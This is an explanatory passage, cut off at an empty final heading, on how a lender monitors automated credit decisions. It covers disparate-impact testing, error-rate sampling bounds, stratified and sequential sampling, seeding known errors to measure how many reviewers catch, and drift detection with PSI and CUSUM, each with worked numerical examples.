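A system can apply its rules perfectly and still produce an unequal pattern. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), who work at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, constructed an example in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. It has two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has thin files, meaning sparse credit records, so the bank's estimates for its members are less certain. The bank is cautious and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

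score = estimated creditworthiness − (caution × uncertainty)

The full formula adds some random error that averages out to zero. The bank approves everyone whose score reaches a fixed cut-off.

Suppose caution is 0.3, uncertainty is 0.30 for ordinary files and 0.65 for thin ones, and the cut-off is 0.35. Two applicants each have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.50. The applicant with the ordinary file loses 0.09 (0.3 × 0.30), scores 0.41 and gets the loan. The applicant with the thin file loses 0.195 (0.3 × 0.65), scores 0.305 and is refused.

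The bank also checks each decision by testing whether two applicants with the same score and circumstances get the same result. They always do, so every decision passes. A person reviewing the thin-file applicant's case would find that the bank had correctly applied a documented rule. But the penalty lowers scores across the thin-file group relative to the other group, so a smaller share of thin-file applicants reaches the cut-off.

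A bank can defend being more cautious with a group whose credit records are sparse, because sparse records make it harder to tell good borrowers from bad ones. But if that group is as creditworthy as others, the bank refuses some people who are as likely to repay as those it approves. It can discover this only by comparing approval rates across many applicants.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues then simulated 200 scoring components, each following a rule of this kind, over 400 time steps. The components all responded to the same signal about losses in the loan portfolio and became more cautious over time. More caution widens the gap because caution is multiplied by uncertainty, which is larger for thin files. In the example above, doubling caution to 0.6 would raise the difference between the two penalties from 0.105 to 0.21.

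Averaged over 20 runs with different random seeds, the gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, yet no check failed. Another version added a control that measured the gap across the whole population. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 percentage points, the control reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction in proportion to the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 percentage points.

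Neither result is much evidence of how large the problem is at a real bank. The gap grew largely because the settings made almost every component more cautious at almost every step. The control had direct access to the true gap and could act on it, so its success is unsurprising. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the control idealised, and they left out delays, mistakes about who belongs to which group, and the cost to the business. They also note that the 0.05 limit has no legal meaning and that the effect sizes will not carry over to real lending.

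The check in the example is also weak, because the bank would have found the gap if it had counted one component's approvals by group, without looking at the other 199 components. The example therefore supports adding up decisions better than it supports the paper's broader concern that components can each be acceptable and still do harm together. Morla and colleagues cite a credit-scoring simulation by Madigan and colleagues that fits this concern better, because several AI agents working together produced a bias that no single agent accounted for.

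Under the American hiring guidelines, an employer looks first at the results of the whole selection process, and examines the separate steps if those results show adverse impact. A bank that worked this way would have noticed the thin-file gap first and then traced it to the penalty.

### How lenders test for unequal patterns

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending, and American lenders have tested for it for decades. Their compliance teams look for two kinds. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race, and a reviewer might find it in a single file. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group without enough business justification. A reviewer can detect it only by comparing groups' outcomes across many decisions.

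Outsiders knew little about this work before *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. Every interviewee who worked at an institution covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending team. The sample left out smaller institutions and state regulators, and people may describe their own compliance work too favorably, so ordinary practice could be worse than the interviewees described.

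The teams usually start by ranking models by how directly they affect customers. They then check that none of each model's inputs is a protected characteristic or an obvious stand-in for one. Some institutions keep red, yellow and green lists of inputs, in which red inputs are forbidden and yellow ones need closer review. Models that approve or price loans get the most thorough review. For these, teams compare results between groups using adverse impact ratios, differences in average scores, and estimates of how much belonging to a group changes the result.

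To make these comparisons, a lender must know which group each applicant belongs to. Lenders generally have applicants' own answers about race only for mortgages, so many estimate race from surname and address for other loans. The regulators accepted this method. Black and colleagues think that this acceptance has discouraged lenders from asking applicants directly.

Errors in estimating people's groups can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose the invented lender's method mistakenly puts 200 people from group B into group A and 200 from group A into group B. If the mistakes are unrelated to who gets approved, the measured approval rates will be about 62% and 51%, and the ratio will rise from 0.76 to 0.82. The lender would pass the four-fifths rule because of these mistakes. In practice, the mistakes may well be related to approval, in which case the measured gap could be either too small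 or too large.

If a model shows a gap, many teams look for a replacement that performs about as well with less disparity. They usually remove one input at a time, retrain the model and see what changes, though several interviewees said this no longer works for complex models. A few institutions generate thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

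Practice varies widely because regulators never specified which tests to run or how large a gap is acceptable. A lawyer at one institution said it often didn't test models built on ordinary credit data because it was confident it could justify them. Another institution compares each group's predicted default rate with its past rate, and treats the model as low risk if it doesn't widen the differences between groups. This shows whether the predictions match past defaults, but not whether a different model would approve more good borrowers from the disadvantaged group. Most testing covers only race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics.

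Much of the testing described in the interviews also takes place before a model goes into use. This testing would catch a model that penalized thin credit files from the start, but not a data feed that broke six months later.

### Executives and examiners

Finding a gap does not oblige a bank to close it. Fair-lending teams advise, but business executives decide whether to adopt a fairer model or accept the legal risk of keeping the old one. By the standards of effective challenge, these teams often have expertise and independence but lack influence. One vendor called the argument over how much performance to give up for fairness "the source of half of my misery in life". Some modellers reject any loss. Another interviewee thought this inconsistent, because banks may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as it ages before they retrain it.

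Banks' efforts to protect independence can also make models harder to fix. Many let only the second line of defence see data on race, so that developers cannot build race into a model. An engineer at one firm said that developers could not see the results of a failed test either, so they knew they had to change the model but not how. Another institution gives its developers an automatic tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race. The institution limits how often they can run the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out the hidden information from the results.

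Interviewees said that supervisors' examinations pushed banks to do this work more than lawsuits did. In employment, the EEOC mostly waits for someone to complain, whereas bank examiners can inspect a lender's testing without a complaint. This matters because a person who was refused a loan cannot see the other 4,999 decisions made that hour and may not know there is anything to complain about. A lawyer at one institution told Black and colleagues that "we go through fair lending exams all the time", and that avoiding an unpleasant one mattered more to the institution than the risk of being sued.

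Examinations also led some institutions to put more effort into documenting their search for a fairer model than into the search itself, because they mainly wanted to show an examiner that they had looked. Testing that depends on examiners is also vulnerable to policy changes. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies that examine lenders, has removed disparate impact from its lending regulation. Several interviewees doubted that firms would test without pressure from examiners, and one who knew the insurance industry, where no regulator required testing, had not seen it done regularly.

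## How much can reviewing a sample of decisions tell?

Comparing approval rates can show that a pattern is uneven, but not whether the decisions behind it were right. To find that out, reviewers have to read the files and judge each case, as an underwriter does. A bank can do this for only a few hundred files if it picks them at random, because the share of errors among them is then an estimate of the share among all the day's decisions.

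That no longer holds if people pick the cases. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for bank examiners, separates statistical samples from judgmental ones, in which examiners choose the cases they think are risky. In one of its invented examples, examiners pull 24 of 100 troubled loans, including the four riskiest, and find five on which the bank should have stopped counting unpaid interest as income. They may report those five, but they may not conclude that 21% of the 100 loans have this error, because they looked where they expected trouble.

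### The rule of three

Suppose the lender's staff review 300 random decisions a day. At three minutes each, this takes 15 hours, so two or three people can do it. One day they find no errors, and a manager wants to know how high the error rate could still be.

If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, a random decision is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

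(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three.

The bound is 1% for 300 clean reviews. The OCC gives its examiners almost the same number, 299 clean items, and asks for 459 if they want 99% confidence. Neither figure depends on how many decisions the bank made, as long as the sample is a small part of them, so a large lender learns as much about its error rate from 300 reviews as a small one does. But if the lender makes 120,000 decisions in a day and the sample has no errors, it still can't rule out 1,200 wrong decisions. If the reviewers find one error, the bound rises to about 1.6%, or 1,900 decisions.

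Tighter bounds require many more reviews. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, a 2026 paper on software that detects AI-written text, calculates that a bound below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean reviews. The lender would need ten clean days in a row, and the bound would apply to those ten days as a whole, so a fault that began on the ninth day might easily escape notice.

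Making a separate statement about each of several groups takes even more reviews. To show that the error rate was below 1% in each of ten regions, with 95% confidence that all ten statements were true, the lender would need about 530 reviews per region, or 5,300 in all, with no errors found. This follows from a formula in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which divides the permitted 5% chance of a false statement among the ten.

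Random samples are especially bad at finding rare errors. Suppose that 12 decisions a day are gravely wrong, perhaps because the system merged the credit records of two people with the same name. Each has a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled, so the chance that a day's sample contains at least one is 1 − (399/400)¹², or about 3%. On average, it would take 34 days for one to appear in the sample, and by then the system would have made about 400 such errors. To have a 95% chance of including one on any given day, staff would have to review about 26,500 of that day's decisions.

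### Finding errors and counting them

The lender can do better if it has some idea where the errors are. Suppose a simple check flags 2,400 of the day's decisions, for example because the stated income disagrees with payroll data. Suppose also that the system made 600 errors that day, 480 among the flagged decisions and 120 among the other 117,600. The lender doesn't know these error counts, but it can draw a separate random sample from each group. This is called stratified sampling, and the groups are called strata.

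The table compares four ways to allocate 300 reviews. The standard error is roughly the typical difference between the estimated number of errors and the true number, 600.

| How staff choose the 300 cases | Flagged | Other | Errors found, on average | Standard error of estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 6 | about 294 | 1.5 | 490 |
| Even split | 150 | 150 | 30 | 316 |
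| Split with the smallest standard error | 61 | 239 | 12 | 272 |
| Flagged cases only | 300 | 0 | 60 | No estimate possible |

The even split finds 20 times as many errors as the simple random sample, but its standard error is only about a third lower. The flagged group contributes about 78 to the standard error and the other group about 307, and the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Reviewing more flagged cases would reduce only the 78.

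To estimate the total number of errors from the even split, the lender has to weight the results. Each flagged case in the sample stands for 16 decisions (2,400/150), while each of the others stands for 784 (117,600/150). On a typical day staff find 30 errors among the flagged cases and none among the rest, so the estimate is 30 × 16, or 480. Without the weights, 30 errors in 300 reviews would suggest that 10% of all decisions, or 12,000, were wrong. On about one day in seven, staff find an error in the unflagged sample, and the estimate rises by 784. The daily estimates average out at the correct 600, but hardly any are close to it.

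A rule published by the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934 gives the split with the smallest standard error. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes it, each group gets reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. To apply the rule, the lender would first have to know how common errors are in each group. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider this generally infeasible for models in use, because learning the variances would take many reviews. Guessing the variances from an automatic score is risky. In one test in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), a rule that relied on such guesses sent too few reviews to the group with the highest scores, where people approved only 77% of the answers.

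Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, propose a compromise. They divide cases into simple groups, sample each group in proportion to its size, and give cases that look doubtful a higher chance of selection within their group. A case that was twice as likely to be picked counts half as much. On 30,000 credit records, this method with 500 reviews was as precise as a simple random sample of about 710. On images of handwritten digits, it was as precise as a random sample nearly nine times as large. But in a data set on breast cancer, choosing cases by score alone, without the groups, did slightly worse than picking them at random. The credit model was wrong about 19% of the time, so the test doesn't show how much a lender with a 0.5% error rate would gain.

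A lender that wants both to correct errors and to know how common they are should probably draw two samples. It could use 200 reviews a day on flagged cases, which would turn up about 40 errors to fix and trace to their causes. The other 100 reviews would be of cases drawn at random from all decisions. One day's random sample would give only a rough estimate of the number of errors, but after 30 days the standard error of the estimated daily average would be about 155. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends a similar approach for audits inside AI companies, in which auditors would use their discretion to choose much of what they examine but select a portion at random to track trends.

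### Looking at the results every day

The 95% in these calculations applies to a single sample reviewed once. Suppose that 1% of the lender's decisions are wrong. A daily sample of 300 will contain no wrong decisions about one day in twenty, and a manager who waits for such a day has a 95% chance of getting one within 60 days. If the manager showed the board only that day's sample, it would seem to show that the error rate was below 1%.

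To guard against this, the OCC requires its examiners to set the tolerated error rate and the confidence level before choosing cases, and to draw a new sample if they want more. If they stop early because they have found serious problems, they may report those problems but not estimate an error rate. These rules suit an examination of limited length, but a lender's daily sampling continues indefinitely.

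Ordinary statistical methods produce far more false alarms when results are checked repeatedly. In simulations for *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), researchers compared six equally good models on 2,000 test items. Two standard tests wrongly indicated a difference in under 4% of runs with a single planned check, but in 30% and 51% of runs with 200 checks along the way. *The Cost of Adaptivity* (2026) reports an experiment in which software monitored an image classifier's error rates in ten categories and could raise an alarm at any time about whichever looked worst. Using ordinary confidence intervals, the software raised a false alarm in all 200 runs before the researchers had introduced any fault.

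A confidence sequence avoids the problem. It is a series of ranges for the error rate, updated as results arrive, with at least a 95% chance that every range contains the true value. The lender can therefore check the results and stop sampling whenever it likes. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, build such sequences for auditors of company accounts by imagining a gambler.

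In a simple version, the gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that 1% of decisions are wrong. Before each review, the gambler stakes half the money on the decision being right, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. Each correct decision then increases the money by about 0.5%, and each error halves it. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty, so reaching $20 is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. This takes 595 reviews if none finds an error, about two days' work for the lender, and each error adds about 138 more. The full method runs a similar game for every possible error rate and drops a rate from the range when the gambler betting against it reaches $20.

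A gambler who staked everything each time would reach $20 after 299 clean reviews, the same number as in the rule of three, but would go bankrupt at the first error. Being free to check the results at any time therefore requires extra reviews, and it can also delay detection. In the image experiment, the valid method gave no false alarms before the fault and detected it in all 200 runs, but the median delay was 7,156 images, partly because the fault built up gradually.

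A long record of good results can also hide a recent change. Shekhar and colleagues estimate a fixed quantity, the misstated share of one year's accounts, whereas a lender's error rate can change. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) therefore starts a new confidence sequence every month and raises an alarm when no single value fits all of them. Xu applied the rule to models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. For a model left unchanged since 2015, the alarm came in April 2018, 28 months into the test, and indicated that the link between the model's scores and actual repayments had weakened. Like control charts, an older way to watch a daily figure, the rule accepts occasional false alarms, but if nothing changes it should run for at least 20 months on average before one occurs.

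### Testing below the alert threshold

Banks have sampled unflagged cases for years in their anti-money-laundering systems. Software raises an alert when a customer's transactions cross a threshold, such as a certain amount of cash deposited in a month. Staff investigate the alerts and report suspicious activity to the authorities. The alerts don't cover cases under the threshold, so they cannot show on their own whether the threshold is too high. In below-threshold testing, staff investigate a sample of cases just under the threshold as if they had raised alerts. If many are suspicious, the bank should lower the threshold.

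The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) lists this among the methods that banks commonly used when the regulator reviewed their systems. One bank had gone further and let a model close low-risk alerts automatically. Its staff checked a sample of the closed alerts, and the bank tracked the percentage that the model had closed wrongly.

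Sampling only the closed alerts makes sense because it takes fewer checks. Suppose the model closes 40% of alerts, and the bank wants to show that wrongly closed ones make up less than 1% of all alerts. That is less than 2.5% of the closed ones, so 119 clean checks are enough, compared with 299 if staff sampled from all alerts.

U.S. Bank began running below-threshold tests in 2007 and later stopped because of the results. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes the case. It is an order by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces money-laundering rules. The bank had capped the number of alerts from its monitoring software, which let it manage with about 30 investigators. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions they had reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a report of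 suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead ended the tests in April 2012.

Its anti-money-laundering officer had written in 2009 that a "regulator could very easily argue" that the tests should lead to more investigations. The bank later reviewed the suppressed alerts, mostly for six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, and filed 1,528 late reports covering more than $318 million. FinCEN announced a penalty of $185 million for this and other failures. The staff who ran the tests had expertise and strong evidence but lacked the influence that effective challenge requires.

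Cases just under a threshold are more likely to be suspicious than those far below it, so the 50% doesn't apply to all the bank's unexamined transactions. The test also can't find a scheme that none of the software's rules measure, since the scheme's transactions may be nowhere near a threshold. To find one, the bank needs to review a random sample of the remaining transactions too. The invented lender could likewise review one sample of applications that narrowly avoided referral and another from all the rest.

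### Checking the reviewers

All these calculations hold only if a reviewer who opens a faulty file notices the fault. Tired or trusting reviewers often don't, and reviewers who approve everything produce a clean sample however many errors the system makes. A bank can measure how many faults its reviewers catch by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue.

Ordinary errors are too rare for measuring how often reviewers catch errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which a natural sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. The lender's random sample contains an average of 1.5 errors a day, and nobody knows about the ones that reviewers miss. If the lender added three seeded errors a day, it would have 100 results in about five weeks. If reviewers caught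 60 of those seeded errors, their true catch rate would be between about 50% and 70%.

If reviewers catch 60% of wrong decisions, the rule of three becomes 3/(0.6 × *n*). A sample of 300 in which they find no errors is then consistent with an error rate of about 1.7%, or 2,000 wrong decisions a day instead of 1,200.

Reviewers also mark some good decisions as wrong, and when errors are rare these false marks can outnumber the real finds. If reviewers wrongly mark a share *f* of good decisions and catch a share *c* of bad ones, the share they mark is *c* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*). Rearranged, this gives the true error rate:

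*p* = (share marked − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Suppose the lender's reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly mark 0.5% of good decisions. If the true error rate is 0.5%, they would mark 0.8% of the decisions they saw, and more than half of those marks would be wrong. The formula gives the correct error rate, since (0.8% − 0.5%) / (60% − 0.5%) is about 0.5%. But if the lender believed *f*, the rate of false marks, was 0.4%, it would get about 0.67%, or 800 errors a day instead of 600. Having a second expert check every marked case is safer, and at this rate that means two or three cases a day. The lender can then discard the false marks and divide the remaining rate by the catch rate to estimate the true error rate.

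*To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, measured both kinds of failure this way for an AI checker. The researchers planted 90 mistakes and counted how many the checker caught. People also examined the 316 problems it reported in real papers to see how many were genuine.

Seeded errors can give a misleading catch rate if they are easier to spot than real ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, all the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. A lender that seeded only wrong figures might overestimate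 reviewers who never notice a missing document.

Seeds can also show why reviewers miss things. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial drafts that sometimes contained one wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and every error when it could look up nine. It corrected an error whenever it looked up the line that exposed it, so it missed errors only when it had not looked up that line. People may behave differently, but a lender could run the same test on its reviewers by recording which documents they open. If a payslip would have exposed the error, reviewers who never opened it need more time or a smaller queue, while those who read it and still missed the error need training.

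The lender has to keep the seeds few and varied. If they are common, reviewers will be more alert than usual, and the measured catch rate will be too high. Staff also have to remove the seeds before anyone counts the day's errors, and make sure none changes a real applicant's result. Seeds placed in the review queue test only the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues propose placing flaws throughout AI agents' work and measuring the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the people. If the lender placed seeds among its unflagged decisions, its daily sample of 300 would miss nearly all of them, however careful the reviewers were.

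## How is a change in the pattern of decisions detected?

The lender's reviewers read 300 of the day's 120,000 decisions, but a computer can count all of them. The counts can show, often within the hour, that the system has started to approve, refer or decline a different share of applicants. Bankers call this drift, a term for any change in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy compared with a reference period.

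To detect drift, a bank chooses a reference period, the categories to count, the segments to count them in and a time window. It then calculates how far the current shares are from the reference shares, raises an alarm if the distance passes a threshold, and has somebody investigate. A poor choice at any of these steps can hide a fault.

### Setting up the comparison

The reference should be a period in which the system worked properly. For a credit score, banks normally use the data on which the developers built the model. Comparing each week with the week before would adjust for the seasons, but it would miss slow changes. If a lender's approval rate fell by 0.1 percentage points a day, it would drop from 60% to 52% in 80 days, but no week's rate would differ from the previous week's by more than 0.7 points. A bank that updates its reference should keep the old one for its auditors, as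 de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend.

The lender's three outcomes are already categories, and banks usually divide scores into bands. Tracking only the average score can miss a change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out that two inputs can drift in opposite directions, one making applicants look safer and the other riskier, leaving the average unchanged.

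A fault often affects only some applicants, so it can be easier to detect in one segment than in the overall approval rate. Suppose the mix-up of monthly and annual income comes from one payroll company, and 5% of applications come from people paid through it. If approvals in that segment fall from 60% to 20%, the lender's overall rate falls only from 60% to 58%. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) reports a similar effect in a fraud model, using simulated card payments. The mix of inputs that drove the model's scores shifted nearly five times as far among fraudulent payments as among all payments. Banks learn which payments were fraudulent only later, so the paper also tracks the 1% of payments with the highest scores. A bank can identify those payments immediately, but which payments fall in that 1% changes whenever the model does.

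Watching more segments or inputs also produces more false alarms. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) checked 22 inputs at every step and raised an alarm if any passed a fixed threshold. Alarms appeared before any drift began, and they did not become more reliable as the drift grew.

Choosing a time window involves a similar compromise. A fault that cuts approvals to 52% for one hour lowers the day's rate only to 59.7%, so a daily check would probably miss it. Shorter windows contain more random variation, but this is a small problem for the lender because, with 5,000 decisions an hour, chance rarely moves the hourly approval rate by more than 1.4 points.

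### The population stability index

Banks most often measure the distance with the population stability index (PSI), a single number for how far a current distribution has moved from a reference distribution. If *e* is a category's expected share, taken from the reference period, and *a* is its actual share now, then

PSI = sum over all categories of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

Suppose the lender's decisions move from 60% approved, 15% referred and 25% declined to 52%, 16% and 32%.

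| Decision | Expected (*e*) | Actual (*a*) | *a* − *e* | ln(*a*/*e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.08 | −0.143 | 0.0114 |
| Referred | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.0006 |
| Declined | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.247 | 0.0173 |

The products add up to about 0.029. None of them can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one category can't cancel a fall in another.

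*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and the usual thresholds to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the bank must rebuild the model. The lender would do nothing under this rule, although its system now declines 350 more people an hour, or 8,400 a day. If all the movement were from approvals to declines, PSI would not reach 0.10 until approvals had fallen to 46% and the system was declining 700 more people an hour.

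PSI also fails when a category is empty. Suppose a software fault stops all referrals, and the system declines those applicants instead. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so PSI is infinite. The version that Potgieter and colleagues set out leaves empty categories out of the sum, which gives a PSI of 0.07. That is below the first threshold, even though no applicant is reaching a member of staff. A bank should find out how its software treats empty categories.

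### Why the thresholds have little behind them

Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that banks use these thresholds without knowing how often they lead to false alarms or missed changes. Both rates depend on sample size. Potgieter and colleagues simulated portfolios of 50 borrowers in ten risk categories whose true shares had not changed. PSI still reached 0.25, the threshold for rebuilding the model, in 24% of the simulations.

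They then simulated a moderate shift, with a true index of 0.10. PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of the simulations with 50 borrowers, but in only 0.03% of those with 500. Potgieter and colleagues count the second result as a failure too, which seems harsh because Lewis's rule requires only an investigation at 0.10. But a rule is hard to defend when its result for the same shift depends so much on the size of the portfolio.

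A quiet week can have the same effect at a larger lender. In *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, Burakov and Sudjianto (2026) calculated a weekly PSI for the number of credit inquiries in loan applications. It jumped in April 2020, when lockdowns cut their sample to as few as 82 applications a week, and stayed moderately high from May. They plausibly treat the jump as noise and the later values as real drift. With 82 applications and ten categories, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.11.

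Burakov and Sudjianto recommend giving every PSI a margin of error and checking that the whole range lies above zero before acting. The margin is a good idea, but their formula makes a poor test. Random differences always push PSI up and never below zero, so with ten categories the range would lie above zero about nine times in ten even if nothing had changed. A chi-square test is more reliable. For each category it squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. For one hour of the lender's decisions this gives

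400²/3,000 + 50²/750 + 350²/1,250 ≈ 155

If the true shares had not changed, the total would exceed 6 in only one hour out of twenty, so chance can't explain the lender's 155.

At the lender's volume, almost any change is statistically significant. Over a full day, the chi-square test would flag a fall of only 0.3 percentage points in the approval rate, which could easily result from more weekend applicants.

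The lender's shift is negligible by the fixed threshold, while the significance test would give the same result for this shift as for a trivial one. Other measures don't settle whether the shift is important either. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose a measure that scales each category's change by how much that category naturally varies, then averages the scaled changes. The result for the lender is 0.14, above their suggested limit of 0.1, so the shift is important by this rule of thumb.

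It makes more sense for the bank to decide in advance how large a change it would accept. Potgieter and colleagues build their test around such a tolerance, for example five percentage points in any category, and a bank can set a second, wider one for a more serious alert. The lender's approvals fell by 8 points, give or take 1.4, which is clearly beyond a tolerance of five. The bank can also base the tolerance on the financial effect of a change. If it knows the default rate in each risk band, it can calculate how much a five-point shift between bands could add to its overall default rate.

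### Finding the cause

An alarm shows that the shares have changed, but not why. Managers may have raised the cut-off score on purpose, or an advertising campaign may have attracted riskier applicants. In both cases the system could be working properly. The inputs can also change when the customers themselves have not. A score described by du Pisanie and colleagues penalises customers with more than two recent credit inquiries. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit for a mailing, every customer gains an inquiry and looks riskier, but none has become less likely to repay.

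The lender can separate some of these causes by running a batch of last month's applications through today's system. If the system now approves 52% of them instead of 60%, the system has changed, and staff should look at recent releases and settings. If it still approves 60%, the new applications differ from the old ones. Staff would then compare the inputs one at a time. This should expose a fault like the income mix-up, because the recorded incomes of one payroll company's customers would have dropped to a twelfth of their usual level.

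### An early warning in a simulation

Some banks may prefer to count only the outcomes they want to prevent. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether watching the whole distribution gives an earlier warning. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which takes the midpoint between two distributions and averages their distances from it. For small changes it is about an eighth of PSI. Unlike PSI it stays finite when a category is empty, and it can't exceed ln 2. They rescaled it into an index of agreement:

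agreement = 1 − (Jensen-Shannon divergence / ln 2)

An index of 1 means that the two distributions are identical. The lender's shift gives 0.995, which is close enough to 1 to seem reassuring, so this measure also needs a carefully chosen threshold.

The simulation had eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited, and compared a monitor that used the agreement index with one that counted prohibited actions. Both monitors checked 400 decisions at each step and were set to give false alarms in at most 5% of the runs without drift. In the runs with drift, the shares of the seven permitted actions changed for 70 steps before prohibited actions became more common, rising towards 35% of the total. A violation occurred when prohibited actions passed 10% of the total. The median warning before a violation was 65 steps with the agreement index and 12 steps with the count.

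The researchers acknowledge that they built that advantage into the test. For 70 steps the count had nothing to detect, while the index was measuring what was changing. If prohibited actions had increased from the start, the count would probably have done as well or better, because it tracks only the category that matters. At a real bank, the shares of permitted actions also change for harmless reasons, such as a new product, and the index would raise alarms for those changes too. The result is a reason to run both monitors, but it doesn't show how much warning a bank would get.

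### How long an alarm takes

The tests above treat each hour or day separately, so they can miss a fault too small to make any single day look unusual. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up the evidence over time. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the chart detected a change after 60 observations, though the change was too small to see on a graph of the raw data.

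Suppose the lender wants to know if its error rate rises from 1% to 2%, and staff review 200 random decisions a day. For simplicity, assume they recognise every error. The chart keeps a running total that starts at zero. After each review it adds the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of that result at a 2% error rate divided by its probability at 1%:

- An error adds ln(0.02/0.01), or about 0.693.
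- A correct decision adds ln(0.98/0.99), or about −0.010.

If the total falls below zero, the chart resets it to zero, so a long good record can't offset later errors. While the true rate is 1%, the total tends to drift down, because about 68 correct decisions cancel one error. Once the rate is 2%, the total rises by an average of about 0.0039 per review (0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.01015). With an alarm threshold of 5, the chart therefore takes, to a first approximation, 5/0.0039 or about 1,280 reviews to raise the alarm, which is about 6.4 days.

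The detection delay is the time or number of decisions between the start of a fault and the alarm. Here the formula gives a delay of 6.4 days, during which the system makes 1,200 extra errors a day, or about 7,700 in all. The formula slightly overstates the delay in this case, and a fuller calculation gives about 5.5 days. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

| Alarm threshold | Delay, to first order | Extra errors before the alarm | Average time between false alarms |
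|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 days | 4,600 | About a month |
| 5 | 6.4 days | 7,700 | Nine to ten months |
| 7 | 8.9 days | 10,700 | About six years |

Raising the threshold by 2 adds two and a half days to the delay but makes false alarms roughly eight times rarer. No method can entirely avoid this trade-off between delay and false alarms. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that for a given rate of false alarms, no procedure has the shortest average delay for every starting time of a fault. In 1971 Lorden proposed judging procedures by their worst-case delay instead, and showed that CUSUM is close to the best possible by that standard. The result assumes that the bank knows what change to look for. If the lender's error rate rose only to 1.5%, a chart designed to detect a rise to 2% would take about two weeks to raise the alarm.

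The lender can shorten the delay by reviewing more files, without raising the rate of false alarms per review. With 800 reviews a day, the alarm would take 1.6 days and the extra errors would fall to about 1,900. At three minutes a file, this would raise the daily reviewing time from 10 hours to 40, the work of five people. The extra reviewing may well be worth paying for, given what 5,800 wrong decisions could cost.

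The same chart is much faster when it follows the system's decisions, because nobody has to read them first. To detect a rise in declines from 25% to 32%, the lender could set the threshold at 15, since the chart now receives 120,000 results a day instead of 200. The alarm would come after about 1,200 decisions, or 15 minutes. If decisions were independent and the normal share of declines never varied, false alarms would be years apart. But that share probably depends on the time of day and the day of the week, so the lender would have to adjust for both. The faster chart also can't show whether the extra declines are mistakes, so the lender needs the slower one too.

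### When outcomes arrive months late

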